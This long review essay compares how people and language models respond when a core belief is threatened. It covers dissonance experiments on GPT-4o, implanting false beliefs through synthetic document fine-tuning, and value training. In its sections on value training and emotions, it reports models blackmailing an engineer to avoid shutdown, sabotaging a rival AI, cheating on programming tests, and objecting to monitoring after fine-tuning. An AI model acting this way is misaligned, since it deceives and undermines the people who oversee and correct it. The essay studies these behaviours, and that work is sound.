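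It is also unclear whether finding meaning helps people recover, since people who feel better may find it easier to make sense of what happened. The study of the 2001 attacks partly addresses this problem because it followed 931 adults and accounted for their mental health before the attacks. Those who were searching for meaning two months after the attacks had more post-traumatic stress symptoms over the next two years, and those who had found some had fewer. Finding meaning seemed to help mainly by reducing people's fear of future terrorism, which is more about danger than about whether the world makes sense.

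Davis, Nolen-Hoeksema and Larson (1998), in *Making Sense of Loss and Benefiting From the Experience*, distinguished two kinds of meaning, making sense of the death and finding some benefit in the experience. They interviewed people before a relative died in a hospice and for 18 months afterwards. Making sense of the death was associated with less distress only in the first year, while finding a benefit was associated with better adjustment later. A study of more than 1,000 recently bereaved students only partly replicated these findings. Students who had made sense of the death had less severe grief, but finding a benefit made no difference by itself, and those who had made sense of the death without finding much benefit did best.

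Random assignment would give better evidence of cause and effect. Margaret Stroebe and colleagues asked people who had lost a spouse four to eight months earlier to write about their feelings, their practical problems or both. None of these groups fared better than people who did no writing. Writing about feelings is not the same as looking for meaning, but the result casts doubt on the idea that people must work through a loss. Replying to Davis and colleagues in *Searching for the meaning of meaning*, Neimeyer (2000) accepted that grief therapy usually does little for people with normal grief, but saw some evidence that it helps after traumatic deaths.

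### Post-traumatic growth

Some survivors report that they have changed for the better. Richard Tedeschi and Lawrence Calhoun called this *post-traumatic growth* and identified five areas in which it occurs: personal strength, new possibilities, relationships, appreciation of life and spirituality. Several of these involve values, as when a man says after a heart attack that he now puts his family before his career.

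Researchers usually measure growth by asking people how much they have changed because of the event. To answer accurately, people have to remember what they were like before, compare that with the present and judge how much of the difference the event caused. People are poor at this even without a trauma. When students estimated how their personalities had changed over four years of college, their estimates correlated on average only 0.22 with the change that personality tests recorded.

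Frazier and colleagues (2009), in *Does Self-Reported Posttraumatic Growth Reflect Genuine Positive Change?*, tested students twice, two months apart, on the qualities that posttraumatic growth is supposed to improve. Between the tests, 122 of the students experienced a traumatic event. The growth these students reported was generally unrelated to the improvement in their scores. Those who reported more growth had also become more distressed.

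Two months may be too short for lasting growth, so the study does not prove that nobody grows, but it does show that reports of growth are a poor measure of it, at least at that stage. Friends and relatives might notice changes that questionnaires miss, but *Investigating the Veracity of Self-Perceived Posttraumatic Growth* (2015) found that they confirmed only the negative changes people had reported.

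People may report growth because it makes the event easier to bear, which would be a kind of reinterpretation. According to *Changing for Better or Worse?*, a study of soldiers sent to Iraq, the usual view is that perceived growth helps people adjust, but some researchers think it hinders adjustment and leads to post-traumatic stress.

Better evidence of real growth comes from Mangelsdorf, Eid and Luhmann (2018), who combined 122 longitudinal studies with a total of 98,436 participants. These studies measured people at different times instead of asking them to judge their own change. Self-esteem, relationships and sense of mastery tended to improve after major events, both good and bad. If people also grow after good events, growth does not require suffering, and probably does not require a shattered worldview either.

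The few studies that asked specifically about values have a similar weakness, because they relied on people's memories of what they had valued before. After an earthquake and after the 2001 attacks, people said that they had come to care more about intrinsic goals, such as close relationships. When the same researchers reminded participants of death in an experiment, participants came to place more value on the goals they already favoured, whether those were intrinsic goals or extrinsic ones such as wealth. If reliable, this result would fit the earlier evidence that a threat strengthens the commitments a person already has.

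A change in values can accompany distress as well as recovery. In a year-long study of 408 people with multiple sclerosis, those who said the illness had changed their values and priorities were more depressed and anxious than others, even after the researchers allowed for how well they had been coping earlier. Those who said they had found a new purpose in life were less depressed.

### Giving up a goal and keeping the value

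Trauma often puts people's goals out of reach. A dancer who loses a leg may keep all her beliefs, but she can't have the career she wanted. If she keeps pursuing it or thinking about it, she may only prolong her distress. Carsten Wrosch, his colleagues and other psychologists who study goals argue that people may do better after an irreversible loss if they let go of what they can't have and turn to something more promising.

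This makes disengagement look healthier than it does in most accounts of threatened beliefs, where it can seem like a failure to cope. It also doesn't have to be deliberate. Jochen Brandtstädter suggests that when a goal is blocked, thoughts that make it less attractive come to mind more easily. The dancer might start to remember the injuries and poor pay she ignored while she was still dancing.

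People who think hard about a lost goal can end up less ready to give it up. Over three months, chronically ill patients who put more effort into working through their emotions came to rate their goals as both more important and less attainable.

Dropping a goal is different from dropping the value it served. Park gives the example of couples who decide, after unsuccessful fertility treatment, that raising a child matters more to them than having a biological child, and try to adopt. They have given up one way of becoming parents, but still value being parents. Another couple might stop wanting children and put their energy into travel. Both have abandoned the goal of conceiving, so a questionnaire about whether they were still trying to conceive would not distinguish them.

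Park describes goals as a hierarchy, in which broad aims such as family or knowledge give rise to narrower ones. A person can replace a narrow goal and keep the broad one. The couple who adopt do this, and so do people who lose someone to violence and then devote themselves to a related cause. Replacing a goal resembles value rescue, since people find a new way to act on something they already cared about. But people replace a goal because an obstacle has blocked their old way of pursuing the value, while in value rescue they have lost a belief that justified it. People who replace a goal therefore don't have to explain why the value still matters.

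Many people recover from bereavement without detaching themselves from the dead, although Sigmund Freud and his followers thought mourners had to do so before they could invest in anything new. Widowed people can no longer plan a future with their spouse, but in one study 69 per cent said, a year after the death, that they tried to behave as their spouse would have wanted. Some of them were probably acting on values the couple had always shared, which the death gave them no reason to doubt.

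## Experiments on belief and value change in language models

Researchers can change a language model's beliefs and see what happens to its values, whereas they cannot take away a person's faith at random. They can show the model different texts in separate conversations, or train two copies of it on different documents, and then ask the same questions each time. Several teams have changed models' beliefs in these ways, but nobody appears to have tested fluid compensation by threatening one of a model's beliefs and measuring an unrelated value.

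*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) counts a model as having a belief if treating it as having that belief helps to explain and predict its behaviour. In this sense, a model can have a belief without believing things as people do.

### Essays about Vladimir Putin

The experiment most similar to those on people used the essay method from research on cognitive dissonance. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o write an essay and then rate Vladimir Putin. In their first study, GPT-4o wrote 150 essays in separate conversations: 50 praising Putin, 50 criticising him and 50 about the normal distribution. For the Putin essays, the researchers told GPT-4o that it could choose freely between praise and criticism, but that they already had plenty of one kind and needed the other.

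The researchers told GPT-4o that the next task was unrelated, and that it should ignore the essay and answer from its broad knowledge of Putin and the world. The model then rated his leadership, impact on Russia, economic effectiveness and vision on seven-point scales. Its ratings were much higher after an essay praising him than after the control essay (d = 2.16), and much lower after a critical one (d = 1.80).

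The second study tested whether offering GPT-4o a choice mattered. It had 900 conversations, 150 in each of six groups. The researchers gave GPT-4o a choice in three groups and told it what to write in the other three. The table gives the average ratings in standard deviations from the overall average, and compares each essay on Putin with the matching control group.

| Essay | Rating without a choice | Rating with a choice | Effect without a choice (d) | Effect with a choice (d) |
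|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praising Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 | 2.01 | 2.75 |
| Normal distribution (control) | −0.10 | 0.01 | | |
| Criticising Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 | 1.37 | 1.83 |

After subtracting the control averages, having a choice added 0.29 standard deviations to the effect of praise and 0.27 to the effect of criticism. Without this adjustment, choice seemed to matter much more for praise (d = 0.98) than for criticism (d = 0.25), but ratings were also slightly higher in the control group that had a choice, which hid part of the effect on the critical essays.

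GPT-4o might have written better essays when it had a choice, and better essays might have influenced it more. To check, the researchers had another model, Claude 3.5, rate the 600 essays about Putin for quality and positivity. Controlling for these ratings barely changed the effect of choice. According to Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025), they found the same pattern with essays about Xi Jinping and Abdel Fattah El-Sisi.

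Lehr and colleagues described the effect sizes as enormous by the standards of research on people, but the comparison is misleading because effect size depends on how much ratings vary within each group. People in the same group will disagree about Putin, so their ratings will vary widely. Here, each group consisted of one model answering the same prompt 150 times, so the ratings probably varied much less, and the same shift would produce a larger effect size. The change in scale points is easier to interpret. When GPT-4o had a choice, it rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher after praising him than after criticizing him, and his impact on Russia two points higher. These are still large differences on a seven-point scale after an essay of about 600 words.

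### Whether the earlier text explains the result

A language model predicts what comes next from everything already in the conversation, so an essay praising Putin makes further praise more likely. Lehr and colleagues call this a context window effect and accept that it may explain part of their result. In particular, it could explain why the ratings shifted even when GPT-4o had no choice. The gap between the ratings after praise and after criticism was 1.76 standard deviations without a choice and 2.32 with one, so about three quarters of the shift did not depend on choice.

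Their main claim relies on the remaining quarter. They argued that carry-over should be the same whether or not GPT-4o had chosen its essay, so the extra shift suggested that it had a "functional analog" of the human sense of self. They thought GPT-4o was most likely mimicking human characteristics, and did not think it was conscious or felt dissonance as people do.

Cummins and colleagues replied in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* that the results can be explained without anything like a self. They found that the tone of an essay shifted GPT-4o's ratings of Putin regardless of who had written it. They also pointed out that seemingly irrelevant features of a prompt can change a model's answers in extreme and unintuitive ways. The control groups may be an example, because GPT-4o rated Putin slightly higher when it had a choice even though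 it had not written about him, but that difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Cummins et al*, denied treating GPT-4o as a person, saying they had claimed only that it mimics dissonance. They also presented new data that they said invalidated their critics' evidence.

The dispute over authorship mostly concerns the part of the shift that appeared even without a choice, which Lehr and colleagues had already suggested was carry-over. To explain the effect of choice in the same way, a critic would have to show that offering a choice matters just as much when someone else wrote the essay. An experimenter could test this by putting the same essay into every conversation, attributing it to GPT-4o in half of them, and separately varying whether a choice is offered. If the offer increased the shift only for essays attributed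 to GPT-4o, its wording alone could not explain the result.

It is also debatable how humanlike the effect of choice is. Lehr and colleagues treated the effect as well established in people, but the largest replication found that having a choice made no significant difference. GPT-4o behaved more like the participants in the classic experiments than those in the replication.

### Why the essays do not test reaffirmation

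In a study by Lehr and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote about Putin and then answered questions about him. Someone who praises a politician and afterwards likes him more has changed her attitude to match her conduct. This is a form of revision, because the attitude that changed is the one her conduct contradicted. The preprint's title described the pattern as "cognitive consistency", which fits this measurement better than "cognitive dissonance", the phrase in the published title.

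Testing reaffirmation would have required a second measure unrelated to Putin, such as how severely GPT-4o would punish a thief. Randles and colleagues included such a measure in their 2015 experiments on people, and adding one to the conversations with GPT-4o would have been easy.

The essays also may not have threatened any of GPT-4o's beliefs. A person who dislikes Putin contradicts herself by praising him but not by criticising him, yet the essays praising and criticising him moved GPT-4o's ratings by similar amounts. GPT-4o may have started with a more moderate view than either essay expressed, but carry-over from the essays to the ratings is a simpler explanation. Even if praising Putin did contradict GPT-4o's opinion of him, few of its other beliefs are likely to depend on that opinion.

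OpenAI has since released several newer models, but nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Putin experiment on any of them. In *AI Through the Human Lens*, Kundu and Goswami (2025) tested several companies' models and some open ones for cognitive dissonance and found that the models contradicted themselves, but they did not repeat that experiment.

### Beliefs that change during a conversation

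Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a question, had them debate or read about the subject, and then asked the question again. The debates concerned moral dilemmas and whether to comply with requests that might be unsafe. After ten rounds of debate, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9 per cent. When the other model tried to persuade it with information, GPT-5 changed its position in 72.7 per cent of cases.

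Models also changed their answers when nobody was arguing with them. After reading long texts by or about political figures, Grok 4 changed 27.2 per cent of its answers to survey questions on subjects such as gun control and abortion. GPT-5 changed 13.5 per cent after reading but only 1.7 per cent after doing its own research online, so random variation alone is unlikely to explain the shift after reading.

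Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which their choices implied a position. Choosing a vegan restaurant, for example, might imply support for veganism. Debate changed 40.0 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4's choices, considerably more than it changed the model's stated positions. It changed 40.6 per cent of GPT-5's choices, but GPT-5's stated positions changed more. A questionnaire alone could therefore give the wrong impression of how much a model's values had changed.

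These experiments measured revision by comparing answers to the same questions before and after a challenge. They do not show whether a model that loses an argument about one moral principle becomes more committed to another. Such reaffirmation would be hard to detect without a careful control, because the experiments also show that ordinary text in a conversation can change a model's answers a great deal.

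Lopez-Sola and colleagues measured a much wider range of beliefs. They gave eight models from six companies two surveys from human psychology. One is about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. The other has 42 questions about subjects such as human nature, truth and morality. The researchers asked each question separately so that one answer could not influence the next. Some conversations began with a sentence that assigned the model an identity, such as "You are a philosopher" or "You are a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes."

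The identities hardly affected the models' general outlook on the world, but they changed many answers on the longer survey, and the tax evader identity changed the most. Both tax accountants also took a more human-centred view of nature, which has no obvious connection with tax. Reaffirmation would be a response to a contradicted belief, but the prompt only assigned a role, so the models may have answered as they expected an accountant to answer. A change in an unrelated value is therefore not enough to show fluid compensation.

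Lopez-Sola and colleagues also tried a 171-word prompt that described a worldview based on mindfulness, emptiness, non-duality and boundless care. It changed more than half of the positions on the longer survey, made the models describe the world as safer (g = 0.58), and led to safer responses to harmful requests. The researchers suggest that worldviews may influence behaviour more deeply than the character a model adopts. But a prompt that recommends boundless care is also an instruction to behave well, so the safer responses may not have come from the new worldview.

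### Changing beliefs by training

A prompt can affect a model only while it remains in the conversation. Training has a more lasting effect, because it changes the numerical weights that determine how the model responds. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared three ways of making a model accept a false claim:

- They told the model the claim in a persuasive prompt.
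- They edited the parts of the model associated with a particular fact.
- They trained the model on about 40,000 documents, written by another model, that treated the claim as true. This is *synthetic document fine-tuning*.

Researchers tested whether a model applied a false claim to related tasks, whether it defended the claim under pressure, and whether its internal activity resembled its response to true statements. One false claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether a model would apply it, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven or estimate how much a bakery should spend on maintaining its equipment.

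Prompts and document training both led models to apply most of the claims, while direct editing usually failed. But the prompted models often abandoned a claim when another model argued against it over four turns. The models trained on documents mostly kept it, and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. Telling them that they had just been trained on something false weakened the belief only slightly. One model, while reasoning about cakes, acknowledged that 350°F was common advice but still chose 450°F.

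Implanted claims that contradicted basic knowledge were less secure. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but recognised the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Trying to overturn one of a model's most basic beliefs might have a similar result, with the new belief appearing in some answers and the old one in others. Slocum and colleagues implanted isolated facts, and they noted that many uses in AI safety may require changing connected systems of belief, or beliefs about what ought to be done. Their experiments do not show how well the method would work for either.

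Training a new model for every claim is expensive. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained one small model to accept any claim placed in a marked part of its prompt. They used documents covering up to 10,000 false claims, then tested the model on new ones. On simple questions, it treated the new claims as true 86 per cent of the time, up from 9 per cent before training. These beliefs were less robust under pressure than those produced by training on a single claim.

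The method would let researchers test many threats to a model's beliefs with few resources. Sutradhar and Roger also found that training on a single false claim damaged a model's ability to tell real things from invented ones, while their own method preserved most of that ability. If a model's values changed after it learned that one of its beliefs was false, this kind of damage could be the cause.

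### Training that changes values

Developers also train models' values directly. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied older versions of Claude, Anthropic's model, which sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown or sabotaging a rival AI's research. They wanted to know which kinds of training would prevent this in situations the training had not covered.

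Training a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations very like those in the tests reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also contained good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of examples that looked quite different from the tests worked at least as well. In these, a user faced a dilemma and Claude gave advice that followed its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. The model trained on this advice also did best in a broader automated check for misbehaviour.

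In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution, combined with stories about AIs behaving admirably, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. The benefits of training on such documents lasted through further training with rewards. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that teaching a model the principles behind good behaviour can be more effective than only showing it examples, and that combining the two works best.

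*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) provides more direct evidence that what a model has learned about its values affects how it interprets later examples. The researchers trained models on documents discussing the models' intended values, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values if the earlier documents differed.

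In these experiments, the explanations helped to form the values. A worldview threat comes later, when the value already exists and may no longer depend on the explanation. If a model learned to be honest partly because honesty helps people make good decisions, evidence that it doesn't help might make the model less honest. But the model might stay honest for some other reason, or because training had made honesty its usual behaviour. To find out, researchers would have to teach a model a value and a reason for it, refute the reason, and then measure the value again.

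Even successful training may not instil a value equally in every context. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one test when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. After training on the constitution, models also gave different answers about what "Claude" thinks and what "you" think. Lindsey (2026) was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, about the Anthropic team that studies models' internal processes. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the successes Kutasov and colleagues reported, since their training on scenarios like the tests also failed to improve behaviour elsewhere. An experimenter should therefore measure a value in several settings before concluding that a threat has strengthened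 or weakened it.

### How to test fluid compensation

A fair test would begin with a belief that supports one of the model's values. For example, a model might usually defend honesty by saying that people make better decisions when they know the truth. Researchers could then threaten that belief with a realistic report of a large trial in which honest medical advice left patients worse off. The neutral text could be a report of the same style and length about a new fertiliser that reduced harvests. Both texts contain bad news, but only the first contradicts a belief that the model uses to justify a value.

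The experimenter would then measure whether the model still thinks the truth helps people, how much it values honesty, and how much it values something unrelated, such as protecting historic buildings. Each question should go to a separate copy of the conversation so that the answers cannot influence each other. Fluid compensation predicts a stronger commitment to historic buildings after the threat than after the neutral text. The question about honesty would test value rescue, although the model's explanation for keeping the value might not be the real one. Lindsey notes that recent models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

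Carry-over could still affect the answers, because the medical report would remain in the conversation. Asking about historic buildings in a fresh conversation would remove the report, but a model without a memory feature would then have no trace of the threat. One solution is to have the model state what it now believes about honesty in one plain sentence, and to begin the fresh conversation with only that sentence. The control group would begin with a similar sentence about fertiliser. This would remove the wording and mood of the original reports while keeping the new belief, at least as text for the model to read.

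A second version of the test would change the belief by training. The experimenter would use thousands of documents to train some copies of the model to believe that honest advice often harms people, and would train other copies on the same number of documents about the fertiliser. The experimenter would check that the belief had changed, using tests like those of Slocum and colleagues, and then ask about historic buildings in a fresh conversation that mentioned neither subject. That conversation would contain no threatening text to affect the answers, and side effects common to both kinds of training would cancel out. Each kind would need several separate training runs, because a difference between two models could come from chance differences in training.

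It would be better to test several unrelated issues on which the model has mild opinions, some in favour and some against. If a model already gives historic buildings the highest possible rating, that rating can't rise. A gloomy text might lower all the ratings, whereas reaffirmation should push each opinion further in the direction it already leaned, as Randles and colleagues found with Dutch students. The experiment should also avoid well-known materials, such as reminders of death and the prostitute's bond, because a model trained on descriptions of the original experiments might reproduce their results.

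Large samples are easy to collect from a model, but they can give false confidence. With 10,000 conversations per group, an experiment would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a d of only 0.04. Rewording the neutral text might easily have an effect of that size. The experimenter would therefore need many threats and neutral texts, and should check that the effect of the threats is larger than the differences among the neutral texts. Testing several models would also help, though Lopez-Sola and colleagues caution that models are not independent because they share so much training data.

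Stronger commitment to historic buildings would support only half of the hypothesis, because fluid compensation also requires that reaffirming one value reduces the effect of a threat to another. To test this, the experimenter could follow Steele and Liu's 1983 study of students. Half of the threatened models would write in support of historic buildings before answering the questions about honesty, and the other half would first write about something they did not value. If both groups changed their views about honesty equally, the unrelated value would not be a substitute for the threatened one.

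## Reasons the human findings might or might not apply to AI systems

Language models differ greatly from people, so they may not respond to a threatened belief as people do, but they could come to do so in at least three ways. People wrote most of the text that models learn from, so a model may imitate how they describe losing a faith and keeping their values. A model may also face the problem any learner faces when its goals refer to a picture of the world that later changes. Or its developers may train it to keep its values whatever it comes to believe.

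### Imitating people in text

Developers first train a language model to predict the next words in an enormous collection of documents, then train it further to answer users as a helpful assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that the first stage teaches the model to simulate many characters, as a novelist does, and that the second mostly selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, the Assistant's beliefs and values then largely determine how the system behaves.

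Some odd effects of training support this account. In one set of experiments, a model trained to answer simple programming requests with insecure code began to express a wish to harm people. This did not happen when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that training shifts the model towards whatever sort of character would give the answers it is trained on. Someone who slips flaws into a customer's program may well be malicious, unlike someone who is only following instructions to write them.

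A model that loses an argument about the soul may respond as it predicts a character like the Assistant would. Human writing includes examples of people who stop believing in God and remain kind, and of others who conclude that nothing matters. But it probably gives a distorted picture of how people usually respond. People who drift away from a belief seldom write about it, so a model's training data would contain few examples of disengagement. The data would also contain decades of psychology papers reporting that threats to a worldview strengthen unrelated values, and far fewer reports of failed replications. A model could therefore reaffirm unrelated values more reliably than people do.

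The character an AI model plays might not be human. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing a secret goal, and the model went on to write that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example in stories about dangerous AI. They consider it extremely implausible that the model's later training encouraged this goal. A model that came to doubt the reasons for its values might likewise follow a familiar plot in which a machine rejects its makers' rules.

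This theory is flexible in some of the same ways as the meaning maintenance model. One Claude model worked out that 3 + 5 = 8 and then denied it, which few people would do. Marks and colleagues interpret this as a failed attempt to portray a character. That interpretation may be correct, but it makes the theory harder to refute. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the theory explains. Anthropic acknowledges that longer training after the first stage might make future systems less like characters.

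### Translating a goal into a new model of the world

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considered agents with a *utility function*, a rule that scores how desirable each possible state of the world is. The rule refers to states in the agent's current model of the world, or *ontology*. Suppose an agent's goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, and it understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects and may not appear in its new model. De Blanc called this an *ontological crisis*, because the agent can't pursue its goal until it works out what the goal now means.

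LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* uses a believer who loses faith in God as its human example, and describes a deep crisis in which the person has to reconstruct their preferences. This is probably not typical, since on most values, Protestants who left their religion changed no more than those who stayed.

De Blanc's solution is to match each state in the new model with a state in the old one and look up its old utility. The match may be uncertain, so the translation uses probabilities. If P(t | s) is the probability that new state s corresponds to old state t, and U(t) is the utility of t, then the utility of s is

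V(s) = Σ P(t | s) × U(t),

where the sum covers all the old states.

To find the probabilities, a program looks for two maps, one in each direction, that let each model simulate the other as accurately as possible. It translates a state from the new model into the old one, uses the old model to predict an action's effect, and translates the result back. This result should match the new model's prediction. Both models should also predict the same observations for the agent. The program adds up the mismatches and adjusts the maps to reduce the total.

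De Blanc tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares, and can tell only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It wants to stand at the right end, but then learns there are five squares. The table gives the best translation from ten runs of the program, with probabilities rounded. The last column shows what would follow if the agent had instead wanted to stand on the second of the four squares.

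| New square | Matching old square | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was old square 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The right end keeps its full value because it looks and behaves the same in both models. An agent that had wanted the second square would value the new middle square half as much, because that square resembles the old second and third squares equally.

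De Blanc called his method for translating an agent's utility function into a new model of the world ad hoc. It is too slow for large models, and it assumes that the agent's senses and possible actions stay the same. How well the method applies to language models is also unclear, because nobody gives them an explicit utility function.

If the procedure worked on a larger scale, an agent that valued people with souls would probably still value people after it stopped believing in souls. The living people in its new model would talk and act as the old model predicted that people with souls would, so the procedure should match the two. Because it matches states only by what they predict, it might also extend that value to a lifelike robot. But if the agent had wanted souls to reach heaven, nothing in the new model would match heaven, and that part of its goal would stop affecting its choices.

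*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives two conditions that together guarantee that a concept in one model can be translated into another. The two models must make the same predictions, but they may explain them with different hidden quantities. The first condition is that we can work out the concept's value from any single part of the system. The second is that once we know this value, knowing one part doesn't help us predict the others. The temperature of a gas approximately meets both conditions. We can work it out from any large chunk of the gas, and once we know it, the detailed state of one chunk doesn't help us predict the state of another.

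When an AI system's worldview changes, it might keep its values by translating its old concepts into new ones that give the same predictions. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, calls this a first answer to the problem. This method doesn't cover someone who stops believing in heaven, because her predictions change too. And even if an agent can translate a concept, it may not go on valuing it.

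### Rescuing the utility function

In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, discusses whether an agent should keep a value after learning that the thing it values consists of something unexpected. He imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could decide that heat does not really exist, and despair. Yudkowsky argues that they should go on valuing it, because the moving particles are heat. In his view, when something we value turns out to consist of something else, we should by default feel the same way about that other thing.

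Yudkowsky is giving advice, not predicting what people or machines will do. He accepts that an agent that stopped caring about warmth would be just as consistent as one that valued moving particles. So he appeals to the intuitions of people who are still confused about what to value, and argues that it isn't sensible to end up valuing nothing.

Some values are harder to rescue because people have attached a mistaken theory to them. Suppose a man thinks that "good" means whatever God wants, and then stops believing in God. He could despair, look for the thing most like God and obey that, or return to the moral feelings he had before he adopted the theory and fit them to his new view of the world. Yudkowsky suggests that a confused person might reasonably prefer the last option.

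People who go back and discard everything they built on a mistaken belief can lose values worth keeping. For example, people may have come to believe in universal rights partly because they thought God had created all souls equal. Someone who rejects that idea and everything built on it might stop believing in rights too. De Blanc's program cannot go back in this way, because it only looks for the closest match to its old goal.

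Neither De Blanc's procedure nor Yudkowsky's requires distress or relief. De Blanc's program reduces a numerical mismatch. Yudkowsky writes of a tension between our emotions and reality, but an agent could resolve it without feeling uneasy. Committing more strongly to something unrelated would not help in either case, because the threatened goal would still need to be translated into the new worldview.

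An agent could nevertheless seem to reaffirm an unrelated value. Suppose it divides its budget between saving souls, preserving historic buildings and maintaining parks, and then finds that nothing in its new model of the world corresponds to a soul. It will spend more on the buildings, but only because it no longer spends money on souls. If it would still give up the same area of park to save a building, its commitment to buildings has not grown.

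### Training for steady values

Developers can also try to make a model's values independent of its other beliefs. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude. Anthropic writes there that when users challenge Claude's identity with philosophical arguments, Claude's security can come from its relationship with its own values instead of from certainty about metaphysics. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, quotes Anthropic's hope that Claude, like people, can try to be ethical without first resolving difficult philosophical questions. The experiments on free will give this comparison some support, since weakening people's belief in free will did not reliably make them cheat.

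Anthropic explains its reasons to Claude because it thinks values imposed from outside are "likely to be brittle". Explanations may help a value survive pressure, but they could also make it depend on a claim that someone later refutes. Anthropic partly addresses this risk by suggesting that Claude can choose to commit to ethics even if its current behaviour falls short.

Training a model to be steady could also teach it to dismiss good arguments as manipulation. To check for this, an experimenter could give the model sound and unsound arguments against a factual belief that supports one of its values. If the training worked as intended, the model should accept the sound arguments and still keep the value.

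### What each route predicts

The predictions in the table are inferences from the three mechanisms.

| Route | Reinterpretation | Unrelated reaffirmation | Abandonment | No change in the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human text | Common, as in human writing | Possible, especially in situations that resemble published experiments | When it suits the character, such as a rebellious AI | When the character would stay committed |
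| Translating a goal | The agent accepts the evidence but redefines the goal | None | When nothing in the new model matches what it valued | When the new model contains a close match |
| Training for steady values | Unnecessary, unless the model has learned to resist arguments | None | Rare, except in situations where the training fails to carry over | Usual |

A model could keep its values through any of the three routes, so the fact that it keeps them is little evidence of why. To find out, researchers would have to vary the supposed cause. To test imitation, they could train one copy of a model on stories in which people lose a belief but keep their values, and another on stories in which people lose both. If the two copies responded to a threat in the same way, that would count against imitation. There is some reason to expect a difference, since Marks and colleagues cite a study in which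 adding descriptions of AIs behaving badly to the early training text made the finished assistant behave worse.

The translation account would be doubtful if a value disappeared even though the new worldview contained a close match for it, or if values survived equally well with and without a match. Training for steady values would fail as an explanation if refuting the reason for a value reliably changed how the model acted, or if models without this training were just as steady.

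### Arousal without a body

In the meaning maintenance model, bodily arousal drives people to reaffirm other values. A language model has no body, but it may have internal states that play a similar role. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing 171 emotions. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories and found a characteristic pattern for each emotion. According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), the patterns differ mainly in how pleasant and how arousing the emotions are.

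Some of these patterns resemble parts of the human sequence. In Anthropic's summary of the work, the pattern for surprise spiked when a user mentioned an attached contract but no contract was attached. The pattern for desperation grew stronger as the model kept failing a programming task, then subsided once the model had passed the tests by cheating. When the researchers artificially strengthened this pattern, the model cheated more often.

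However, the desperation subsided after the model passed the tests it had been failing, not after it affirmed something unrelated. An experimenter could look for fluid compensation by measuring these patterns after threatening one of the model's beliefs, and again after the model writes in support of an unrelated value.

Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence that the Assistant has an emotional state that persists in the network's activity, although the model can refer back to emotional content earlier in the conversation. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) do not think the lack of bodily arousal rules out emotion. But they point out that human emotions also narrow attention, speed up decisions and change motivation for a whole episode, and they argue that Claude's patterns do none of this. They infer this largely from the network's fixed structure,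 so it would be worth measuring directly. The evidence that arousal causes reaffirmation in people is weak, so finding something like arousal in a model would not be a strong reason to expect reaffirmation.

### Memory, further training and other people

A model without a memory feature returns to its original beliefs at the start of each conversation, so it has no time to gradually lose or rebuild its values, as a person may after leaving a religion. Many copies can also run at once, so one copy might abandon a value in a long conversation while thousands of others keep it.

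Further training has lasting effects, but it can change beliefs and values together. Chua and colleagues, in *Consciousness Cluster* (2026), trained GPT-4.1 on 600 short examples in which it claimed to be conscious and to have feelings. They tested it on 20 preferences that the examples had not mentioned. After training, the model sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down, objected to people monitoring its reasoning and said it wanted more autonomy.

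GPT-4.1 may have drawn these conclusions from a new belief about itself, or it may have learned to play a conscious AI. Telling the original model to act as if it were conscious shifted its preferences even more, so role-play can produce the same pattern. Either way, if a value changes after researchers train a model to hold a new belief, they can't assume that the model was responding to the loss of its old belief, because the training may have changed the value directly.

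Habits, friends, family and a reputation to protect may help former believers keep their values. A model has no family, and Anthropic notes in Claude's constitution that Claude may also feel it lacks the traditions and predecessors that help people with existential questions. A model's developers may provide some outside support, since they can retrain it if it starts to lie. Repeated training might also work somewhat like habit.

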